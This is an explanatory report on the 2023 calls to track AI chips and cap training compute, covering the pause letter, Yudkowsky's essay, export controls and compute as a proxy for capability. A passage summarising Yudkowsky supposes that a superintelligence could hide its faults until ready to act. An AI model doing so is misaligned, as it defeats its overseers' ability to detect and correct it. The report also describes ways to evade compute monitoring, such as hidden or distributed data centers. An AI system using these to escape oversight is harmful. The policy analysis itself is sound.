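# The 2023 calls to track GPUs and monitor AI computing power internationally

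## What is there to track, and who was tracking it before 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, several prominent people and organizations called on governments to track the computer chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects and governments to monitor large pools of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, went further in *TIME* magazine, calling on governments to track every GPU sold. The leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material and facilities under agreements with states. António Guterres, the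 UN Secretary-General, said he was open to something similar.

These calls share the premise that computing power, or "compute", is the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily find and count. Anyone can copy software and data at almost no cost, whereas a physical chip sits in one place and serves one user at a time. How far the premise is true depends on what the chips are, who makes them, and what "tracking" means.

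### From a graphics card to a training run

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that engineers first built to draw images. It has many cores that work in parallel, whereas the central processor of an ordinary computer has a few powerful cores that handle a few tasks at a time. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, need the same kind of processor. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) explains that training or running a network comes down to a huge number of identical matrix multiplications, which a program can spread over the cores of a GPU.

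A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, software feeds data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights, and it repeats this thousands or millions of times. Researchers give the size of a run as a total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse.)

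Simple division shows why the largest runs need so many chips. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day, so

$$\text{chips needed} = \frac{\text{FLOP in the run}}{8.64 \times 10^{19} \times \text{days available}}.$$

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a Harvard researcher's proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training, calculates how many "H100-days" it would take to train various models. The last column below shows these figures divided by 90, which gives the number of H100s needed to train each model in 90 days.

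| Training run | FLOP | H100-days | H100s to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 3,640 | about 40 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ | 29,600 | about 330 |
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.47 million | about 16,300 |

A single H100 would need about 4,000 years to train the projected model. These numbers are for chips running at full rated speed the whole time. Chips in real training runs fall well short of that, so real clusters have to be bigger.

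The chips also need fast connections to each other. A large model has too many weights for the memory of one chip, so developers split it across several. After every adjustment, the chips must exchange results before any of them can continue. A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for this. The quality of the connections is also much of what separates an AI chip like the H100 from the GPU in a gaming computer. Shavit leaves gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 out of his scheme and gives their slower links as the distinguishing mark. A rule about AI chips would exclude the home gaming computers that a rule about "all GPUs" would cover.

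*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and rose by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The amount of computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. If that rate held for the whole period, better chips explain a factor of between 40 and 90. Most of the rest came from spending more money on more chips, and the amount of hardware involved makes frontier training (the training of the most capable models of the day) conspicuous.

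Sastry and colleagues think that most AI compute goes to inference, the everyday running of finished models for users, rather than to training. Running one copy of a model may take a few dozen chips or fewer. Proposals to monitor compute concentrate on training because creating a frontier model leaves a large physical footprint, while running a single copy leaves hardly any.

### Three meanings of "tracking"

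A government could keep a register of who owns each chip and where it is. It could monitor workloads, meaning what the chips compute. Or it could look for buildings that hold thousands of chips. People call all of these "tracking", but they differ greatly in cost, intrusiveness and what the government learns.

Sastry and colleagues sketch a chip register in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, each chip carries a unique identifier, and auditors check the ledger for missing chips. A regulator would learn how much compute each organization holds, and therefore the most it could train by itself. With 1,000 H100s, for instance, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take more than three years. But most developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so the register would list the cloud company rather than the developer using the chips. The register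 would also be incomplete from the start. Shavit points out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

Workload monitoring targets what people actually worry about, but it is much harder. Shavit observes that training a useful model and training a criminal one require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The same chips also run climate simulations. A chip executes a long stream of elementary instructions, and an outsider cannot easily infer their purpose. Some coarse signals exist. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much each customer computes, and for many customers that alone rules out a frontier training run. Network traffic also helps, since a cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data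 from nearby storage.

Any finer monitoring requires looking at code, data or weights, which are trade secrets and sometimes include other people's private information. Sastry and colleagues warn that naive monitoring of this kind could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. To try to avoid this problem, Shavit proposes chips that log fingerprints of the model during training for inspectors to check afterwards. Even if that worked perfectly, it would cover only the chips inside the scheme.

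Buildings are the easiest place to start. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. A data center for such a machine can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a power supply. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An analyst with satellite images could find most of them without anyone's cooperation.

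The analyst could not tell from above what a data center contained, and most large ones hold general-purpose servers rather than an AI supercomputer. An owner who wanted to hide an AI supercomputer could, at extra cost, build it underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of none underground. If developers learned to spread one training run over many smaller sites, searching for big buildings would become much less useful.

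The methods work better together than alone. Inspectors need a list of a company's chips before they can examine a random sample of them, and a suspiciously large electricity bill at an address with no registered chips is a good reason for a visit. None of the methods can track a finished model, because, as Shavit notes, others can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs.

### Few factories, many buyers

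The case for a register rests mostly on how the industry makes its chips. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, NVIDIA designed over 90 percent of data-center GPUs, but it owns no factories to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly set up an unregistered rival.

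As of 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips at "14 nanometres" or below, which efficient AI training requires. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure anything on the chip. An inspectorate could plausibly watch that many factories, and Shavit thinks it could count their total output of AI chips with methods close to those used for nuclear fuel, such as continuous video of key machines.

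Tracking gets harder after the factory. Other firms, in less concentrated parts of the industry, cut the silicon wafers and package the chips. Data-center operators buy most of the finished chips, but some go to universities and individuals, and owners resell them. Shavit's estimates imply that the world had fewer than two million AI chips in 2022. A registry could manage that many, though each resale could introduce an error.

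The concentration may not last either. Sastry and colleagues note that in 2023 Huawei put a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in its phones, and that some observers feared American export restrictions were speeding up China's effort to build its own supply chain. Others replied that China had started that effort long before the restrictions. Either way, a register that depends on the cooperation of a few Western and East Asian firms becomes less effective as soon as a serious producer does not take part.

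### What existed before the calls

The idea predates 2023. In 2018 Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that writers on AI policy treated computing power as a background condition. He wrote that hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" governance than software and data. He expected training to stay in a small number of central facilities while the use of trained models spread to devices everywhere. Later proposals rely on roughly this difference between training and use. Hwang's argument remained general, and the tools he listed were export controls, trade and industrial policy, regulations and standards. He also cautioned that methods for learning from less data might one day make compute matter less.

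Four years later, the United States government restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the restrictions on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added high-performance chips and the computers that contain them to the list of goods that need a licence. From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to send these goods to China or transfer them within it, and in most cases officials would start from a presumption of denial. The rule also covered some chips made in foreign factories that rely on American technology. The stated grounds were weapons design, military modernization and surveillance,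 and did not include accidents with powerful AI systems, which worried several of those who called for tracking in 2023.

Under a licensing system of this kind, officials review one transaction at a time. A company that wanted to ship controlled chips to Shanghai had to apply for a licence, but an ordinary sale in Texas or Germany needed none under the new entries, so the applications could not provide a full record of who held which chips. The nearest thing to tracking was the end-use check, in which the Bureau verifies that a foreign buyer is what it claims to be. Under a policy issued the same day, if a host government's inaction blocked a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on a list of unverified parties. Continued obstruction would start a further 60-day process towards the Entity List, which carries stricter licence requirements. These enforcement measures applied to particular firms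 under suspicion. No global register of AI chips seems to have existed. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues still discussed one only as a proposal, and how to mark each chip cheaply and in a tamper-proof way was an open engineering question.

Before 2023, the companies that sold and used AI compute knew the most about it. Cloud companies had their billing records, and AI companies knew about their own training runs. Outside researchers, such as Epoch, pieced together estimates of the training compute for notable models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the developer announced it publicly.

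### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2023

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, the model that the pause letter takes as its yardstick.
- **About 20 March 2023:** Shavit posts the first version of his paper, roughly a week before the pause letter becomes public, so it cannot be a response to the letter.
- **28–29 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute makes its open letter public. The letter bears the date 22 March.
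- **29 March 2023:** *TIME* publishes Yudkowsky's essay.
- **22 May 2023:** OpenAI's leaders propose an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts".
- **12 June 2023:** Guterres says he is favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.
- **18 July 2023:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- **17 October 2023:** The US Commerce Department announces an expansion of its chip controls, which Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's alert, summarizes two days later.
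- **25 October 2023:** The Federal Register prints the new chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- **26 October 2023:** Guterres launches a UN advisory body on AI.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires companies to notify the US government of training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and to report large clusters.
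- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- **December 2023:** The UN advisory body publishes its interim report.

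## What did the pause letter ask for, and could "more powerful than GPT-4" be measured?

The first of the 2023 calls was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of under two pages that appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a binding moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

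The institute wanted companies to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules with independent experts, who would also audit how the companies applied them. AI research could continue under the proposal, and companies could keep selling and improving their existing models.

The letter mentions computing power further down, in a list of seven things for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel. One is "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability". The others are new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, auditing, legal liability, funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The institute did not specify how large a pool had to be to require tracking, who would track it, or whether tracking would be national or international.

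The letter also did not specify how anyone would verify the pause, as reporters noted at once. Kahn's *Fortune* article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) pointed out that the letter neither defined a model's "power" nor gave a method of verification. The *Wired* article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* made the same point about verification and said that a government moratorium within six months seemed unlikely.

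In a newsletter about the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed better hardware monitoring among the things a pause would allow time for. But outsiders would have needed that monitoring from the first day of the pause to know whether a company had stopped, and they had only the company's word. A draft of the letter that reached journalists described GPT-5 as already in training. An OpenAI spokesperson told *Wired* that it was not, and the final text does not mention GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Apart from Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, hardly anyone outside the company could have checked.

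It was also unclear when the pause would end. The letter asked for at least six months. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), described the request as a pause until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also included a still broader condition, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter overall in his blog post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, but worried that this burden of proof was not far from a de facto ban.

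The institute supported its call to limit compute by quoting OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their training compute grew. The institute said that point had come. But a ceiling at GPT-4 is stricter than what OpenAI described, because a limit on growth still allows each training run to be larger than the last.

### Signatories and critics

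Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, among them those of Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executive of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies with the most work to pause.

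Some signatures were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names, and pranksters added other people's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China, as examples. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Not all the real signatories shared the institute's fears. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told *Wired* that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers and signed because people had barely had time to explore ChatGPT before GPT-4 replaced it.

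Four researchers whose work the letter cited in its first footnote responded in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accused the letter's supporters of "fearmongering and AI hype" that drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

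The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. The FAQ adds that the two concerns are not mutually exclusive and lists the institute's work on the EU's AI Act and on American standards for AI risk. This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't address the complaint about the pause itself. A halt to larger models would have left GPT-4 and everything else already on the market alone, so it could have done little for a worker or an artist whom existing models had harmed.

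Other critics saw a commercial motive. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that drawing the line at GPT-4 targeted OpenAI and gave everyone else time to catch up. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that "This is not about one company". Whatever the motive, a ceiling set at the level of the leading model binds its developer first. In response to the related worry that other countries would overtake the United States, the FAQ said that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. If that is right, OpenAI would keep its lead too.

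Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer who ran the company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He saw no realistic way to implement it without governments, and he thought that governments pausing technologies they do not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. The institute had already accepted that governments might have to step in, since it named them as the fallback. Mowshowitz agreed with critics that government enforcement would have very serious drawbacks, but said that a voluntary six-month pause would avoid them. He also defended targeting training, arguing that a small group could easily do almost everything after that stage in secret.

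Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the DAIR statement with three others, made the narrower complaint to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Altman similarly said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

### From "powerful" to a quantity of arithmetic

The institute answers Mitchell in the FAQ. It writes that most researchers agree the total computation in a training run is "currently" a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the institute describes the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4".

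A model's size and training compute are different things, and neither measures its power, meaning what it can do. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, yet its training took nearly twice as much computation because DeepMind used far more text. A rule based on size would rank GPT-3 above Chinchilla, and a rule based on compute would do the reverse.

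Compute has a major advantage over a direct test of ability because developers know it in advance, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. A rule against *training* powerful models needs a criterion that applies before or during the run, and the planned number of operations is about the only one available.

The April brief explained what governments might do with such a criterion. The second of its seven recommendations was to regulate access to computing power. The institute gave the same reasons for this as other advocates and proposed four measures.

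- Governments should make access to large amounts of specialized AI compute conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. The developer would have to include a detailed plan for reducing the risks and consider what others might do with the model further down the line.
- Governments should monitor how data centers in their own countries use compute.
- Regulators should shape the supply chain so that chip firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, can alert them to large unauthorized training runs.
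- High-volume sellers of computing components and large cloud companies should check who their customers are, as banks must.

The last item was a response to two gaps in the 2022 American export controls. Officials learned little about equipment piling up inside the United States, and Chinese companies had trained models on chips they rented from cloud providers instead of buying.

Of the four measures, customer checks were the closest to existing practice, since cloud companies already kept billing records, and firmware alerts were the furthest from it. The brief cites Shavit's scheme for these alerts, but Shavit wanted chips to keep logs that inspectors would read afterwards. To raise an alarm, a chip would have to detect that its own multiplications were part of a forbidden run spread over thousands of other chips. No government could have had this working within a six-month pause. The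 institute acknowledged in the FAQ that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The brief's section on compute sets no limit in FLOP, although the institute had enough information to propose one. The brief reproduced an estimate by Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had used about 7,000 percent more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and about 700 percent more than Google had used for Minerva, the next-largest model. A 7,000 percent increase is a factor of 71. GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so GPT-4 would have taken about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$.

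The gap between GPT-4 and other models made the measurement problem less serious in March 2023 than Mitchell's remark suggests. If GPT-4 took eight times as much compute as any other known model, a regulator could have set a threshold at half or a third of GPT-4's total without covering any other company's existing model. Companies might have argued about the exact figure, but it would have made no difference to the models they already had. That changed as other developers reached the same scale.

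### GPT-4 converted into chips

The usual estimate of training compute needs only two numbers, the parameters in the model and the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

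$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4, because the company has published neither number. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, instead estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run. It labels the estimate "low-precision". Rounded to $2 \times 10^{25}$, this is about 34 times Chinchilla's total.

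At the H100's rated speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and on the reasonable assumption that chips in a real run achieve 40 percent of it, the number of H100-days in a run the size of GPT-4's is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 579{,}000.$$

To finish training GPT-4 in 90 days, a developer would need about 6,400 H100s. OpenAI used older chips, so this number is an H100 equivalent. The table repeats the calculation for Chinchilla and two later models, using Epoch's estimates of their training compute. The last column is for a cluster of 200,000 H100s and generously assumes that it runs as efficiently as a small one.

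| Model | FLOP | H100-days at 40% use | H100s to finish in 90 days | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 17,000 | about 190 | 2 hours |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 579,000 | about 6,400 | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.85 million | about 20,600 | 9 days |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 13.3 million | about 148,000 | 67 days |

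These figures would have helped anyone checking a six-month pause. At 40 percent use, a company with fewer than about 3,200 H100s could not start and finish a GPT-4-sized run within six months, even if it used them for nothing else. At the chips' full rated speed, the number falls to about 1,300. Inspectors could have ignored smaller owners who were not pooling chips with others, a group that included nearly every owner in 2023.

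Counting chips is much less useful for checking the largest owners. A company with 200,000 H100s could exceed a GPT-4 ceiling between two monthly inspections and spend the rest of the time serving customers. Inspectors would need logs of what the chips had been doing and some way to tell that the logs were complete.

Outside estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for disclosure by the developer. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A regulator who relied on test scores to enforce a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have wrongly accused Alibaba of exceeding it.

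A stranger case is Inflection-2.5, from the American company Inflection AI. The company reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on Epoch's figures. But it had reported $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ for the earlier Inflection-2, and the new model beat the old one on a range of tests. Epoch therefore assumed that the new model had taken at least as much compute, and recorded $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ for both. This assumes that a better model needs at least as much compute, but a regulator using compute as a proxy for capability would want to know whether that is true.

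All this guesswork results from secrecy. The developer knows how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently, and an auditor with access to its records could calculate the total amount of computation to within a few percent. If OpenAI disclosed the total for GPT-4, it would therefore be possible to measure whether another model used more. Better access to records would not settle whether the amount of computation is a good measure of a model's power.

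### How well does training compute stand for power?

As of March 2023, training compute had been a good proxy for capability. OpenAI had increased it by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and each generation was plainly more capable than the last. Epoch can infer a model's training compute from its test scores only because the two rise together.

Computing power and ability rise together among models of about the same age. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and Epoch allows for this by leaving older, less efficient models out of the comparison. A fixed compute limit doesn't account for these gains. To hold abilities at GPT-4's level, the limit has to be lowered every time methods improve, or developers will pass GPT-4 while staying under it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a sense of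 the speed. Epoch expects abilities that appear in the best models to be widely available in less than a year, in open models small enough for a personal computer.

Measuring a model's training compute also requires deciding which computation to count. The formula above covers pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then refine the model with selected examples and reward it for good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so a regulator could have ignored post-training.

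Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more computation in post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it was far cheaper because post-training had been so small. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train can be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the test.

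GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The exact figures are secret, but Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperforms it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, says the model was widely seen as disappointing. If governments had announced a pause in the spring of 2025 on everything "more powerful than GPT-4.5", with training compute as the test, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 without breaking the rule.

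Epoch thought this break between training compute and capability was temporary. It reasoned that, at the 2025 rate of growth, post-training would soon be so large that tripling it would nearly triple total training compute, so labs could no longer make large gains with small increases in the total. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. If so, compute stopped being useful for ranking models for a year or two, while training methods changed, and then regained some of its usefulness. That gives some support to using compute as a proxy for capability, though a regulator would not have known in advance which years it would fail.

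Reasoning models also use much more computation each time they answer. Letting a finished model work for longer can improve its performance, but training totals do not include that computation. It also makes training computation harder to estimate from test scores. Epoch does not apply its test-score method to OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their scores reflect computation during the test as well as before it.

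Experiments also complicate the measurement. According to press reports that Epoch collected, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 to try out ideas and the rest for final training runs and serving customers. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A developer can also have a large model write training data for a small one, and Epoch sees no obvious answer to whether the large model's training compute should then count towards the small one's total. A regulator could avoid these problems by limiting the chips a company owns instead of the size of each run. But that limit would also cover chips used to serve customers, which the institute never meant to restrict.

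Most of these weaknesses mean that a developer under a compute ceiling still has many ways to make a better model, so the ceiling slows progress without stopping it. A harmless model could also exceed the ceiling because its developers wasted compute, but this is less worrying because an audit can clear it. Compute works better as a proxy for choosing which developers to examine than for deciding what to forbid.

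The other difficulty is the number of models. The FAQ described the pause as addressing "a very small pool of actors". Epoch AI has since counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Of these, 14 have estimates above GPT-4's $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, and they come from seven developers, two of them Chinese. Epoch gives no estimate for another eight but judges that they passed $10^{25}$. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total in late 2026 must be higher.

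Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends up to May 2025 to project how many notable models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, five times GPT-4's scale. It projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Although raising it would keep the workload manageable, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Officials in the European Union, whose AI Act has a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, face the same choice.

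### What came of it

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. When OpenAI said that it was not training GPT-5, it was describing plans it already had. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in an institute press release (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" a slowdown might occur. After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger models.

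In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute made its requests on compute more concrete by asking for compulsory registration of large accumulations of computing resources. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) proposed that governments first map the large concentrations of AI compute on their territory and the supply chains behind them, then require reports on large training runs, and finally license such runs. This sequence was more workable than the one in March, because officials would know where the chips were before they told anyone to stop using them. The institute also reported that no company had developed the shared safety protocols that the pause was meant to allow time for.

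The idea of slowing down returned in July 2026, when employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the tools to pace development, which the 2023 letter had lacked. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the news agency ANI summarized in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

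In March 2023, Anthropic's only comment on the pause letter was that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. The company has since committed to the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for anyone else, and Altman has pledged that OpenAI will match it. An evaluator working inside a company could in principle see its training logs and test its unreleased models, and so would not have to estimate a model's power from test scores or a count of chips. But the commitment is voluntary and covers only the companies that make it. Amodei's other two steps need the agreement of competitors and governments, which the institute failed to get in 2023.

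## What did the call to track all GPUs and enforce a ban by force propose?

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and the tracking of every GPU sold, and said governments should be willing to enforce the ban by airstrike. *TIME* published the essay on 29 March, as newspapers were reporting the pause letter. Yudkowsky thought the letter's six-month halt would be better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

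### Why six months would not do

In the essay, Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superintelligence under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. He explains his reasons at more length in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). Developers do not write an AI's behavior line by line, and they don't know what the individual weights in a trained model do. Engineers usually make unfamiliar machines safe by watching them fail and fixing them. But a superintelligence might hide its faults until it was ready to act, and its first serious failure would leave nobody alive to fix it.

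It took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky writes that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it doesn't kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. Thirty years is sixty times the six-month pause that the letter asked for. The comparison is weak as a forecast, since the length of one research effort is little guide to the length of another, but his conclusion only requires that the work is unlikely to take months.

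The argument also needs a premise about warning. If researchers could tell which training run would produce a superintelligence, they could stop just before it. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, so he wants to stop well short of the danger. His case is then:

1. A superintelligence that anyone builds with present methods will kill everyone.
2. Learning to build one safely will probably take decades, and nobody gets a second try.
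3. Nobody knows how much further development can go before someone builds one.
4. Therefore all large training runs, everywhere, must stop now and stay stopped until the safety problem is solved.

### What each measure is for

The moratorium is indefinite because of the second premise and worldwide because of the first. In an example from the 2026 essay, a data center in Iceland would endanger an American as much as one in Texas. Yudkowsky accepts that the ban might begin in the United States, in which case China would need to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage.

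For the same reason, he allows no exemption for governments or armed forces. A military superintelligence would be as deadly as a commercial one, and a secret military project would give every rival a motive to start its own. He considers one exception, for AI that developers train solely on biology problems, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it talks or plans. He would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

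Yudkowsky would also shut down the large clusters. A ban on training alone would leave the hardware in place, and the largest owners could break the ban within days. Checking that a cluster is switched off is also much easier than checking what it is computing. But large clusters also run finished models for customers, so shutting them down would have reduced services that the pause letter did not restrict.

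He also wants a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and he wants it to fall over the years as training methods improve. The essay gives no figures, but later researchers supply some. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, a ceiling that starts at $C_0$ would have to fall after $t$ years to

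$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}.$$

Starting from $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling would be about $4 \times 10^{21}$ after five years and $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ after ten. One H100 at its rated speed can perform that last number of operations in about five hours. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, a ban meant to last thirty years would, within its first ten, cover computations small enough for a single machine.

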